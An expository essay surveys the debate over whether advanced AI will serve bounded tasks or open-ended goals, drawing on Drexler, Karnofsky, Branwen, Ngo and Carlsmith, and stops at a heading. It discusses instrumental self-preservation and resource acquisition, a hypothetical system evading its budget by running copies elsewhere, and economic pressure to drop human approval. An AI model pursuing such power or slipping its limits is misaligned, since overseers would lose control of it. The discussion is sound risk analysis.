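# Will advanced AI be built for bounded tasks or for open-ended goals?

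## What counts as a bounded or an open-ended AI system

Forecasters who write about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, disagree about what people will build it to do. Some expect developers to build it mostly for jobs with a definite end, such as "fix this bug and report back". Others expect systems that pursue aims without end, such as "keep our product's revenue growing", either because such systems would be worth more to their owners or because training for hard tasks would produce them even if developers didn't intend it. A user could give both of these example requests to the same AI model.

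A bounded task is a goal that a system can fully meet with limited effort, in limited time and within a limited part of the world, after which further action gains nothing. A request to remove a bug and write a report is bounded, because once the model has done both, carrying on would waste electricity or break something else. An open-ended goal has no point at which further effort stops adding value. A request to increase revenue is open-ended, because revenue that grew by 5 percent could have grown by 6, there is always another quarter, and no amount of advertising or lobbying would complete the task.

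That definition of a bounded task follows *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety. The entry gives "make as many paperclips as possible" as a clear example of an open-ended goal. The instruction covers every paperclip anywhere, now and in the future, and more effort always yields more of them. A narrow subject therefore doesn't make a goal bounded, though people often assume it does. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky making the same point around 1990, saying that a machine whose only goal is to play the best possible game of chess could serve that goal by converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery.

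### Where the limits go

A user or developer can limit an AI system's time, its resources, or the part of the world it touches, or can set a stopping condition. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's account of how its models should behave, gives an example of a time limit: a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant proposes to complete all the reservations within 24 hours. A resource limit restricts how much money or computation the system may use. *The advantage of not being open-ended*, a forum post on AI design, describes a hypothetical program with 10,000,000 processor cycles to divide between improving itself and improving a chess program. In another of OpenAI's examples, someone asks a coding assistant to fix the memory leak in one image-processing function, and the assistant should change only that code. A stopping condition defines when a task is done. For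 example, a chess puzzle that asks for mate in three is finished once the solver finds the mate.

The remaining way to bound a system is to limit how much success is worth. Arbital illustrates this with the Disney cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and the broomstick floods the workshop. Suppose the broomstick's goal gives its top score, 1, to any outcome in which the cauldron is at least 90 percent full by one o'clock. Filling the cauldron beyond 90 percent then doesn't raise the score.

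Developers can combine these limits. OpenAI suggests recording the permitted tools, latest time and maximum cost for each job. It also wants every grant of autonomy to have a shutdown timer, after which the assistant does nothing until somebody confirms a new one. The manager could turn the revenue request into a bounded task in the same way, by asking the assistant to raise sales by 5 percent before December, spend no more than $20,000, and then stop. This may not be everything the manager wanted.

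Some of these limits, such as a deadline or a budget, can restrict a system while leaving its goal open-ended. A commenter on the chess post objected that if a chess program can always get better, a system working on a fixed budget would still gain from any way around the budget, such as running a copy of itself on another computer. On this view, the limit should apply to what the goal requires.

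Capping the value of success changes the goal, but whether the task is bounded also depends on how the system chooses its actions. Call the score U and a plan of action π. A broomstick that picks the plan with the highest expected score, written E[U | π], can never be certain that the cauldron is full, because its camera might be faulty. One more bucket always raises the probability a little, so it keeps adding water and still causes a flood. Arbital proposes a different rule, under which the system finds a plan with E[U | π] ≥ 0.95, carries it out, and does no more. More laborious plans then no longer count as better, so the task is bounded in the full sense. It is harder to say whether a very capable system would keep to such a rule.

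### Systems that run on and systems that stop

Never switching off and having an open-ended goal are independent properties, though they are easy to confuse. All four combinations exist or are easy to construct.

| | Bounded goal | Open-ended goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Stops** | Translating one sentence | Making as much money as possible in a single trading day |
| **Keeps running** | A thermostat holding a room at 20 degrees | Keeping a product's revenue growing |

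A system can run indefinitely and still be bounded if each of its tasks is bounded. A thermostat may run for thirty years, but once the room reaches 20 degrees, it has no more to do until the temperature changes, and extra equipment would not make the temperature any more correct. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) lists persistence and goal-directedness as separate properties of AI agents and mentions a modern relative of the thermostat, the Kubernetes operator. This program compares the state of a group of computers with the state an engineer has specified and applies known corrections when the two differ. It can do so indefinitely without ever having a reason to add more computers than the specification calls for.

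The trading program is the odder case. It shuts down at the closing bell, but that deadline doesn't limit how much profit it tries to make before then.

The number of "always-on" products on the market doesn't show how many AI systems are open-ended. Vendors often use the term for persistent agents, which stay in service across many sessions and start work without a new prompt. A persistent agent that keeps a shared calendar free of clashes has a bounded task, so it belongs in the same cell of the table as the thermostat, however much planning the calendar takes.

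### Tools, agents and means to an end

Whether a system acts at all is a separate question. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) distinguished a tool from an agent by the instructions each follows. Both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. The tool then shows a person the calculation, along with the alternatives and their likely results, while the agent carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. A tool AI, then, displays an answer or a plan and leaves people to act on it, whereas an agent carries out actions itself, in software or in the world, over many steps.

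Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions of an agent from computer science and found that all of them include the power to affect an environment. They contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute transactions worth millions of dollars on its own. They also observe that the same model may have a very different profile depending on the tools and surroundings a developer gives it, so "tool" and "agent" often describe a product better than a model.

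Both agents and tools can serve either bounded or open-ended goals. An agent fixing a bug for a manager may edit files, run tests and try again for an hour, but its task is still bounded. A tool can serve an open-ended goal if the manager asks it for advice on raising revenue every Monday and follows it.

"Goal-directed" needs a more careful definition, because the word "goal" can be used very loosely. In the comments on *Superintelligence 16*, an online reading-group post about tool AI, one reader remarked that any process can be described as having a goal, probably even a nuclear explosion. In that loose sense, Google Maps has the goal of setting the pixels on the screen to show the shortest route. In the stricter sense, a goal-directed system chooses its actions for their expected effect on some outcome and adjusts them when circumstances change. The thermostat barely qualifies, since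 it follows a fixed rule and compares no alternatives. A coding agent fits the definition much better if it drops a repair that fails the tests and looks for another.

Such a system may also have instrumental goals, pursued only as a means to something else, such as money, computing power and staying switched on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a wide range of final goals would lead to the same few instrumental ones, and Drexler reproduces his list: self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Much of the worry about open-ended goals comes from this list, since a system that can always use more of something will always have a reason to acquire it. Drexler replies that pursuing such long-term goals would merely waste resources if the task is bounded in scope and duration.

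### Three things people call a goal

An AI system's "goal" can mean the goal a user states, the objective a developer used in training, or the goal, if any, that the trained model has learned. People arguing about open-ended AI often shift from one meaning to another.

The stated goal is the easiest to find, because someone wrote it down. For example, "Keep our product's revenue growing" is an open-ended stated goal.

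The training objective is a mathematical quantity. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts to earn more of it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the objective as typically the total reward accumulated over time. A developer training a coding model might give a reward whenever the model's program passes a set of tests, and score each attempt separately. Each scored attempt is an episode, a stretch of training or work with a start and an end. That objective doesn't include revenue or anything that happens after the episode ends.

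The learned goal is whatever outcome the trained model steers toward. It might match the training objective, or it might be something that correlated with reward during training, such as approval from the person checking the work. Or the model may have learned many habits but nothing that deserves to be called a goal. We can't tell from the reward formula which of these happened, because it describes what training rewarded, not what the model learned. Drexler devotes a chapter to part of this point, arguing that reinforcement learning systems are not equivalent to reward-seeking agents.

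The three can differ. A model with no lasting goal of its own could work on the manager's revenue for a year and stop as soon as the manager told it to. A model that had learned an open-ended goal could fix the bug, report back and stop, and the manager couldn't tell from that one job that it had such a goal. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a paper published by OpenAI, uses "user-alignment" for a system's propensity to follow the goals a user specifies, so the term describes how well the model's behaviour matches the stated goal.

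OpenAI also has a rule that its models may pursue only goals entailed by their instructions. They must not adopt others, such as making revenue for OpenAI, evading shutdown or accumulating computing power. OpenAI still cited the rule in March 2026, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. Such a rule is good evidence of what a developer wants its training to produce, but tests on the models are needed to find out what the training did produce.

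### From tool AI to AI services

Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tool AI in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. He thought the institute simply assumed that advanced AI would be an agent maximising something. Two years later, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* sorted advanced systems into four "castes", which *Superintelligence 15*, a post from a reading group on the book, summarises. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts autonomously in pursuit of objectives that may be very long-range. A tool differs from all three in not being goal-directed. These categories overlap. An oracle can be a tool, or it can be a goal-directed agent that its builders have confined to answering questions, and Bostrom thought there was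 only a fine line between genies and sovereigns. A sovereign also need not be open-ended, since the reading group's guide points out that an AI that worked in an office and took over nothing would count as one. The genie is the closest of the four to a system for bounded tasks, and Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* treats the two as the same thing (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a human's). In 2019 Drexler proposed a model called comprehensive AI services, in which general capability comes from many task-focused services rather than a single machine. One of these services is developing new ones, and agents are just one class of product.

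### What "rare" could mean

People who expect open-ended superintelligence to be rare may mean that nobody will ever build one, or, more weakly, that developers will build a few but far more bounded systems. Others mean that any open-ended systems will be self-contained, with actions and effects that stay within the task, resources and permissions people gave them.

These claims need different evidence. A single counterexample would disprove the claim that nobody will build an open-ended system, so its defender has to explain why no company, government or hobbyist would ever want one or produce one by accident. The claim that there will be few survives that counterexample, but we can infer little from it about the consequences without knowing how much a few could do. Whether a system is self-contained depends on how it behaves, not on how many such systems exist. A bounded goal doesn't guarantee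 self-containment either. Arbital acknowledges that a broomstick under the 95 percent rule could still fill the cauldron by flooding the whole workshop, because the rule doesn't forbid excess. Conversely, a program that searches for ever larger prime numbers on one isolated computer has an open-ended goal but may cause no trouble for anyone.

It also matters whether the forecaster means a stated goal or a learned one. If a stated goal is enough to make a system open-ended, the claim that there will never be an open-ended superintelligence looks very hard to defend, since one customer with a sufficiently capable agent could create one by typing the sentence about revenue. If the goal must be learned, the claim is about what training does to a model, and it could be true even if many customers typed that sentence.

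## The case that advanced AI will be built as bounded services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, made the fullest argument for expecting bounded systems in *Reframing Superintelligence*, published while he was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He started from how companies develop software and what their customers pay for, whereas earlier writers had mostly pictured a superintelligence as a mind with purposes of its own, because minds were their only examples of intelligence. Drexler reasoned that customers want particular jobs done, and that a large enough collection of systems for particular jobs could do anything a general machine could do. Few people would then have much reason to build a machine with goals of its own.

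He argues both that AI development is heading this way and that it should. He thinks the prediction and the advice agree because the safer way to build AI is also the easier way. They could still differ, because a design's safety helps predict what companies will build only if those companies care enough about safety to choose it.

### How separate services could cover everything

Drexler concludes that an AI system doesn't need to modify itself, exist continuously or pursue aims in the wider world, and that people expect these things mainly because living creatures do them. An animal has to carry all its abilities in one body, keep that body alive and learn mostly from its own experience, but software doesn't. Drexler's example is self-driving cars, whose developers can pool millions of miles of driving a day, train a new version centrally, test it and send it to every vehicle, so no individual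 car needs to learn anything. The released version can be fixed and still work well, much as an expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems in her field.

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. In a 2018 talk, he described AI systems as doing something that someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". On this view, the limits are part of the client's request. A manufacturer who asks for a turbine design wants it by a certain date and at a certain price, and would consider a system broken if it kept refining the design for ten years.

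No single service needs every skill, since a system that drives a car doesn't have to prove theorems. When customers need a new skill, Drexler treats developing it as another service. If a hospital wanted help with a job that no existing system could do, some AI systems would ask the staff what they need, others would design and train a candidate system, and others would test it and monitor it in use. Each of these tasks has an end. Drexler counts the whole collection as generally intelligent, even if none of its members is, because it can keep producing new services. He would automate AI research in the same piecemeal way.

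Drexler points to human organisations as evidence that specialists can together be this capable. Nobody could design, finance, build and run a chemical plant alone, but a company can. Its organic chemists need little of what its accountants know, and the managers who coordinate them need only a fraction of what either group knows. Drexler expects AI to divide up in the same way, because knowledge comes in loosely connected blocks that separate systems can learn in parallel. He found the same pattern inside a single neural network, a translation model built by Google researchers. One component of the model sent each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks chosen from a pool of thousands. The small networks all had the same design, but during training they came to specialise in different aspects of grammar and meaning without anyone assigning them roles. This is good evidence that specialisation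 is efficient, but weaker evidence for separate services, since all those specialists were inside one model that Google trained as a whole.

Curing cancer is a harder test because it sounds like one enormous goal. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) had used it to illustrate how a superintelligence might go wrong, since a machine told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replies that it is hard to see why a developer would treat cancer research as a single job for a single machine. The work already consists of running experiments, modelling cells, managing projects, reviewing proposals, allocating funds and treating patients, and the law already requires human oversight of several of these. AI systems could do each job far better than people do while doctors, patients and regulators kept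 their present roles. None of the systems would have curing cancer as its goal, even though many people would share that purpose.

### A translator that knows everything

Drexler's favourite example is translation, because it separates how much a system knows from how much it is trying to do. A system should know chemistry to translate a chemistry textbook well, and it should understand something about human motives to translate a novel. Other books call for knowledge of history, sport or engineering. There is no obvious point at which more knowledge stops helping, so developers would want an ideal translator to know practically everything. In the 2018 talk, Drexler described such a system as a mathematical function that takes in one string of characters and gives out another. It could know more chemistry than any chemist, but its task would still be finished once it had translated the book.

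Developers can bound a task without defining it formally. As Drexler describes it, developers of translation software do this through the examples they train on, the way they score the output and the computing power they allow. This matters for the forecast because nobody could define most useful jobs exactly.

The translation example shows that a system can be both superintelligent and bounded. It doesn't show how many systems will be both, and Drexler leaves open how many other tasks resemble translation. He also says that an autonomous corporation could create enormous risks if it used the same breadth of understanding to maximise profit without constraints. The manager who wants revenue to keep growing is asking for something closer to that kind of profit maximisation than to a translated book.

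Drexler also argues that broad training need not give a system open-ended goals. Researchers reward some systems for seeking out unfamiliar situations, a form of "curiosity", and let them explore simulated worlds with no fixed assignment. People acquire life goals along with their skills, but in his view practising bounded tasks, however many, doesn't by itself produce a life goal. Even if exploration did produce a worrying agent, he suggests, developers could extract its skills into a smaller system that lacked the agent's goals and much of its information. He still sees special risks in human-like training, and mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot whose developers chose training objectives that included making conversations last as long as possible. The argument establishes that broad skills and narrow goals are compatible, but experiments are needed to show whether a given training method gives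 a system broad skills without broad goals.

### Why better optimisation might narrow a system

Drexler argues that optimising an AI system for a bounded task limits what else it can do. A car optimised for racing, for example, can't carry a load of passengers. Abilities that a task doesn't need take resources to build and run, so the more thoroughly a developer optimises for the task, the fewer of them remain. He says that optimised components "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". Writers on AI risk, by contrast, often treat optimisation as the source of the danger, because they expect a system to go further in pursuit of its goal the harder it optimises.

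A cap on the value of a task can limit the resources worth spending on it. Suppose a finished translation is worth at most $10 to a customer and computing costs $2 an hour. Any plan that takes more than five hours loses money, even if the translation is perfect. In general, let a system's score be V − cR, where V is the value of the result, R is the quantity of resources used and c is the cost of each unit. If V has a maximum, no plan that uses more resources than that maximum divided by c can beat doing nothing. A stronger optimiser will find a cheaper plan that does the job, but it still can't gain by exceeding this limit. If V has no maximum, as with revenue, there may be no such limit, and a stronger optimiser may find profitable uses for all the resources it can get.

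Drexler says this conclusion holds only if the objective is limited in space, time and scope, and the score penalizes both resource use and unintended effects on people. These penalties needn't match market prices. Developers could set the penalty for computing above its market price to discourage planning that the task doesn't require.

But the charges have to be accurate. In the example, a system that could run on somebody else's computers without that use counting against its score would have no limit on that part of its resources. Charging for harm to other people is even harder, because somebody has to put a number on the harm. Drexler hopes that separate AI models, trained on large collections of news, law, fiction and recorded opinion, could help by predicting what people would object to. The safety of the original system would then depend partly on the quality of those models.

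### What a general agent would add

If services can do everything, the case for a general agent has to rest on its doing something better. Drexler responds to two reasons people had for thinking such agents almost inevitable. The first was that AI capable of improving itself would turn into an agent. He answers that many separate tools can improve AI technology without any of them improving itself. The second was that a general agent would be too valuable not to build. He answers that buyers want particular tasks done, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient, and that a single agent would need all the same abilities in a machine that is harder to inspect. With separate services, a customer can also have one system propose a plan and a competing one look for faults in it, while criticism from another part of the same agent is less useful.

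The blogger Scott Alexander put the point more simply in his *Book Review* of the report (2019). Evolution had to produce a single human body that could run, lift and fight, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines, and each does its job far better than a body can. Alexander saw no more reason to combine a translation program with a Go program than to combine those three machines.

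Alexander was less sure that nobody would want an agent. He imagined a paperclip factory using 2019-era AI. The system would study past production methods and suggest improvements for a person to review, and output might rise by 10 percent. A superintelligent agent free to devise its own strategy might do far better, and Alexander thought this difference alone would eventually create pressure to build one. He noted that Drexler disagreed, but said he didn't understand Drexler's reasons.

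One answer is that Alexander's comparison makes the services too weak. Drexler's collection would include superintelligent planners and designers, as well as agents, as long as each had a bounded job. In the 2018 talk, Drexler classed autonomous cars as agents because they plan and act. The owner of a paperclip factory could have one service redesign the machinery, another negotiate for steel and a third run the production line. If the owner wants to sell a certain number of paperclips at a profit, it isn't obvious what a single agent with an open-ended goal of making them would add. Such an agent might, however, save the owner from having to decide what to ask for next, which could be worth a lot.

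Drexler thinks someone will probably succeed in building open-ended agents "unless actively prevented", because scientific curiosity and the old ambition to build a human-like machine will keep people working on them. He also acknowledges that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. So he predicts only that open-ended agents will arrive late and be relatively unimportant, because services will have come first.

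### Who keeps the strategic decisions

Competition might still force people to hand over control, since a company or army that waits for human approval could lose to one that doesn't. Drexler accepts this for what he calls tactical decisions, because nobody can approve each move of a missile interceptor or a high-speed trading program in time. But strategic decisions unfold more slowly and have higher stakes, and people often disagree about what counts as success. An AI good enough to make an excellent decision could also offer a person several excellent options. American planners have revised their country's nuclear strategy over decades, even though it provides for a counterstrike within minutes. Leaders could similarly approve in advance a plan that lets machines respond quickly, and in an emergency they could still scan a list of options and pick one.

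In a deliberately uncomfortable example from the 2018 talk, a commander asks AI systems for plans that make different trade-offs among damage to enemy forces, civilian deaths and international opinion. Drexler expects the commander to want to see the choices, partly because no machine can be sure which trade-off the commander would prefer, and partly because people who have power don't want to give up power.

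Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler over several months, doubted that this would last. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he considers a chief executive who can no longer improve on the strategy one AI system recommends or on how another carries it out, so the company has no reason to keep paying the executive. If enough people like this were removed, the separate services would become one system that makes decisions and acts on them, quite possibly with an instruction such as "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

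Drexler's argument is strongest for people who hold power themselves and enjoy it. A general or a company's founder may well insist on making the final choice. But shareholders have already handed strategy to somebody else, and they would give up no authority they now use by replacing that person with a cheaper and better system. Strategic and operational decisions also overlap. If a company lets AI set its prices, write its advertisements and answer its customers, those choices may settle much of its strategy before the board meets.

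### Thinking without acting

Karnofsky's argument for tool AI supports a similar conclusion. His distinction between tools and agents implies that calculating the best action and carrying it out are separate steps. If so, improving the calculation doesn't add the ability to act. A route planner that predicted traffic better than any human would still only display a route, and its developers would have to do extra work to make it drive. A superintelligence could therefore be a tool simply because its developers built only the first step.

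Drexler's services are limited by their tasks, though many of them act in the world. Karnofsky's tool can be given any task, but a person must approve its plans before they take effect. This makes Karnofsky's version more vulnerable to a shortage of human attention, because someone who has to approve 10,000 small steps will be tempted to approve them automatically. The essayist Gwern Branwen later argued that users would also turn tools into agents because agents are more useful.

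The two steps may also be harder to separate than they are in a route planner. Alexander pointed out that people and animals act in order to think. They choose where to look, which books to read and whom to ask for advice. AI systems had solved very difficult problems without doing this in an agent-like way, but he wondered whether systems that could direct their own inquiries would eventually do better. If so, a tool would need to take many small actions to finish its calculation. Those actions could be harmless, such as running a search or testing code, but its developers would have to decide which ones to allow.

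*Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, a philosophy paper, cites the economist Robin Hanson for the view that developers are unlikely to build general agency into AI explicitly. General agency is the ability to act in many different kinds of situation. This view fits Hanson's broader expectation that advanced AI would arrive as many modest systems rather than a single dominant one. If hundreds of firms each sell a product for a particular market, none of them needs a machine that can act in every market.

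If Hanson is right, general agency would have to appear without anyone intending it. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* argues that a specialised system can't develop general agency on its own, because learning gives it new beliefs, while new aims can come only from its existing aims or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. The paper's main example is AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human. AlphaZero's aim is to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. It can derive the aim of moving a particular pawn from this, but no amount of improvement will lead it to seek out opponents, as it might if it wanted to win as many matches as possible.

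The reasoning is plausible for a finished program that changes only by pursuing its existing aims. It applies less well to AI development, because training changes a system from outside and could give it broader aims than its developers intended. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* also describes a machine whose aims were broad from the start. The machine is told to produce pig iron from iron ore, and it seems specialised until it becomes clever enough to notice how much ore lies under people's houses. The paper argues that anyone is unlikely to build such a machine by mistake, because real machines have much more specific instructions than we tend to imagine. That was true of AlphaZero, but it is less true of a model that accepts any instruction written in English.

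### Tasks that don't divide

Ngo had a more basic objection that applies even if everyone wants services. He argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weaker ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. To write his critique, for example, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which drew on conversations, reading and background knowledge and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how to divide that work between a service for understanding ideas and a service for writing essays.

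Ngo accepted that a capable AI might have parts, but he doubted that people would have specified those parts' jobs or could even understand them. Machine learning systems had repeatedly done better when researchers trained them as a whole and let them develop their own internal divisions, as with the small networks in Google's translation model. Ngo remarked that if any useful piece of computation counts as a service, then so does each lobe of the human brain, and calling the lobes services doesn't make a person any safer.

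A system made of bounded services would also need to choose and combine them for tasks nobody has met before. Ngo argued that this would take broad knowledge, excellent planning and very long episodes, because the coordinating system would have to carry out complicated plans from start to finish. If the coordinator had a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue it. He guessed that Drexler would divide the coordinator into bounded services too, which would return the argument to how competitive a system divided in this way could be.

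Alexander raised a related problem about jobs with few past examples, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack. People handle these with common sense drawn from thousands of unrelated subjects. Drexler agreed that some services would need a broad model of the world and the ability to learn as they went, but said a system could have both without being an agent. His answer is consistent with the translation example, but it gives up much of the specialisation that made services look so different from a general machine. The difference then depends mostly on the services' tasks being bounded.

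Ngo was closer to Drexler on timing. He broadly sympathized with the idea that AI services could replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single system better than humans at nearly everything. He thought the services model described the early steps well but the later, more dangerous period badly.

### What general-purpose models changed

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report appeared. Developers later found that one model trained on a very wide range of text could translate, summarise, write code, answer medical questions and hold a conversation. Such models mostly replaced the separate systems that Drexler had expected for these jobs. A general-purpose model can both translate and plan a vehicle's path, although Drexler had written that an efficient translation system would never do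 the second task.

Two of Drexler's own examples help explain why. If a translation system benefits from knowing chemistry, history and human psychology, its developers will end up with a system that can do more than translate. Drexler also reported that Google trained a single network on 12 language pairs using no more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) than it had used for one pair. Its results were reasonably close to those of the best single-pair models. His argument about optimisation assumed that a system built for one task has to bear the cost of any other abilities it has. When a company sells the same model to translators, programmers and doctors, those abilities are part of the product, and millions of users share the expense.

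Four years after the report, Drexler accepted much of this. He said he had envisioned specialised systems, and that large language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his claim that a single general system would be too complex to be practical. He now thought that general agents might be easier to develop than he had supposed, and that people would probably develop them. He also observed that a language model without goals of its own can play the part of an agent that has them, whether it is prompted to do a bounded job or to plan world conquest.

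He kept the rest of the model. Developers still adapt general systems to particular roles through further training and instructions, and generality makes the systems easier to adapt. Most requests to a language model were still separate tasks that end, and its developers could choose whether to give it a lasting memory or let copies communicate. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than a well-organised group of systems with focused tasks.

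Drexler's remaining defence is narrower than his original one. In his 2019 account, customers had little reason to ask for an open-ended agent, and the systems they already used couldn't become one. A translation program couldn't run a company whatever its owner asked, so anyone who wanted an open-ended agent would have had to develop it. The owner of a general-purpose model that can use tools may only need to write a different instruction. Drexler's forecast now depends much more on what people ask for, and on whether training leaves the model with any goals beyond what they asked.

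## The case that open-ended agents will be built

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* responds to the idea of tool AI. It argues that agents would get more done than tools, because nobody would have to approve each step, and would be more intelligent, because they could choose what to study and what to try. If so, a company that sold only tools would have a slower and less intelligent product than competitors that sold agents.

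This is an argument for agents, but an agent can have a bounded task. Using it to predict open-ended superintelligence also requires a reason why people would give agents open-ended goals, or why agents would acquire such goals in training.

### The person who approves each step

Branwen's economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less, because the other parts take up a growing share of the time. His example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a person checking the program's decisions accounts for half of the delay, improving the program can at most double the speed of the whole process.

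Suppose each decision takes 20 seconds, 10 for the program and 10 for the person. A program ten times faster cuts the total to 11 seconds, and one 100 times faster cuts it to 10.1. In general, if the person takes a fraction h of the original time and the program becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1/(h + (1 − h)/s). This factor can't exceed 1/h, which is 2 when h is one half, however large s becomes.

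The incentive to remove the person grows as the program improves. With the original program, skipping the check would cut each decision from 20 seconds to 10, doubling the speed. With the program that is 100 times faster, skipping it would cut each decision from 10.1 seconds to 0.1, making the process about 100 times faster. Branwen thought owners might then replace the person with an AI that was worse in many respects, as long as it was quick or cheap.

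In some jobs, human involvement eventually makes the results worse as well as slower. Branwen gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, players left most of the game to the program and picked among the moves it suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, decided more and more games, and people's contribution shrank to preparing opening moves. AISafety.info's *AI may pursue goals*, part of an introduction to AI risk, argues that once a tool plans much better than people do, keeping them in charge of its activities makes it less efficient and less profitable.

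Chess suits this argument unusually well because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Amdahl's law also applies with full force only when the machine must wait for a person to approve every step. A person could instead approve a plan and a budget once, then check a sample of the results while the agent keeps working. The law is therefore a strong reason for a trading firm to stop approving individual trades, but a much weaker reason to stop deciding which markets to trade in. When Drexler separated tactical decisions from strategic ones, he had already accepted that people need not approve individual trades.

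Firms also have reasons to keep people involved despite the delay. Branwen cites Knight Capital, a trading firm, as an example of how hard it can be for people to find a fault and intervene before losses mount. He accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters might slow the adoption of agents, or even stop it in places. But he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain because customers want results more than advice, just as a driver would rather be at the destination than have good directions to it.

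### Choosing what to learn

Branwen put more weight on his claim that agents would be more intelligent. A tool in his sense learns from whatever data people give it, while an agent can look for the data it needs, which can make a very large difference.

Suppose a program has to find the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material melts. Each measurement shows only whether the material is solid or liquid at one temperature. If the program receives measurements at random temperatures, it will need roughly 1,000 of them to find the melting point to within a degree or so. If it can choose the temperatures, it can start at 500 degrees, rule out half the range, test the middle of what remains, and repeat until it finds the melting point after ten measurements. Branwen cites a mathematical result for a toy problem in which choosing the examples reduces the number needed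 to reach an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

An AI may be unable to learn some skills without acting. A large collection of random robot-arm movements might not include one successful grip, so a program that could only study them would have no success to learn from. A program that controlled the arm could repeat its best attempt with small changes until it succeeded. Branwen's other example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that the human games didn't contain.

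Branwen also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent that only reports its answer is a tool, so an agent can match the tool by holding back when acting wouldn't help, and do better when it would. He says the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting, and must look far enough ahead for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses. He adds that agents can be harder to build and can take much more computation to train.

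The proof concerns only how well each kind of system could perform at its best. A buyer also cares about price and risk, and may prefer a machine with fewer options because it can go wrong in fewer ways.

Branwen also uses a very broad idea of an action. Many of the actions he lists take place inside the computer, such as deciding which words in a sentence to concentrate on or how long to compute before answering. Language models choose which words to concentrate on all the time, and a translation program doesn't become an agent by doing so. His examples are good evidence that systems benefit from controlling their own thinking, but weaker evidence that they benefit from authority over bank accounts or factories. The two kinds of control are harder to separate in experimental science, where a system may have to operate equipment to learn anything new, although a laboratory could still limit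 the equipment and the budget.

### How strong are the incentives?

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems that would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. These systems would also make and carry out plans using a model of the world accurate enough to represent what they could gain by having more power. Carlsmith tried to estimate how likely it was that people would have strong incentives to build such systems once they became possible and affordable.

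Carlsmith thought so mainly because planning is useful. Someone who wants to launch a product or win an election usually can't succeed by trial and error, and has to work out in advance which actions will lead to the result. The same is true of many smaller jobs along the way, such as gathering information or allocating money. AI systems that couldn't plan would be much less useful.

Training methods might produce systems that plan, even for jobs that don't require planning. Developers lack large sets of examples for most useful tasks, so it may be cheaper to train one system that understands the world broadly and learns new tasks quickly than to automate tasks one at a time. Carlsmith noted that training on large amounts of internet text already made it hard to keep a system ignorant of its own situation. He also thought planning might develop as a by-product of optimising a system hard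 for something else, such as predicting text, and that developers might not be able to tell when this had happened.

Carlsmith uses "incentives" to cover all of these routes. If people will pay for tables and the cheapest wood is flammable, there is an incentive, in his sense, to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants a table that burns.

Carlsmith put the probability of strong incentives to build such systems at 80 percent, assuming they became feasible by 2070, which he thought 65 percent likely. That gives a 52 percent probability of both. Most of the remaining 20 percent came from the possibility that planning and strategic understanding are less useful than they look, so that collections of specialised systems, or neural networks that don't really plan, do nearly all the work. He had seen people predict too often that an AI would need some ability because humans use it for the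 same job. For example, it was unclear whether the systems that wrote complex code or played the strategy game StarCraft in 2021 planned at all, though one might have expected both tasks to require high-level planning.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate of the overall risk of an existential catastrophe from about 5 percent to more than 10 percent, but he gave no new figure for the incentives. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* lists the probabilities and main objections of outside reviewers recruited by Open Philanthropy. One of them, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the risk was at least 5 percent, but called that number "much too low". People can disagree this much about the total risk and still agree about the incentives, because the total also depends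 on how hard they think it will be to control the systems and to recover from failures.

### When the best plan is to build an agent

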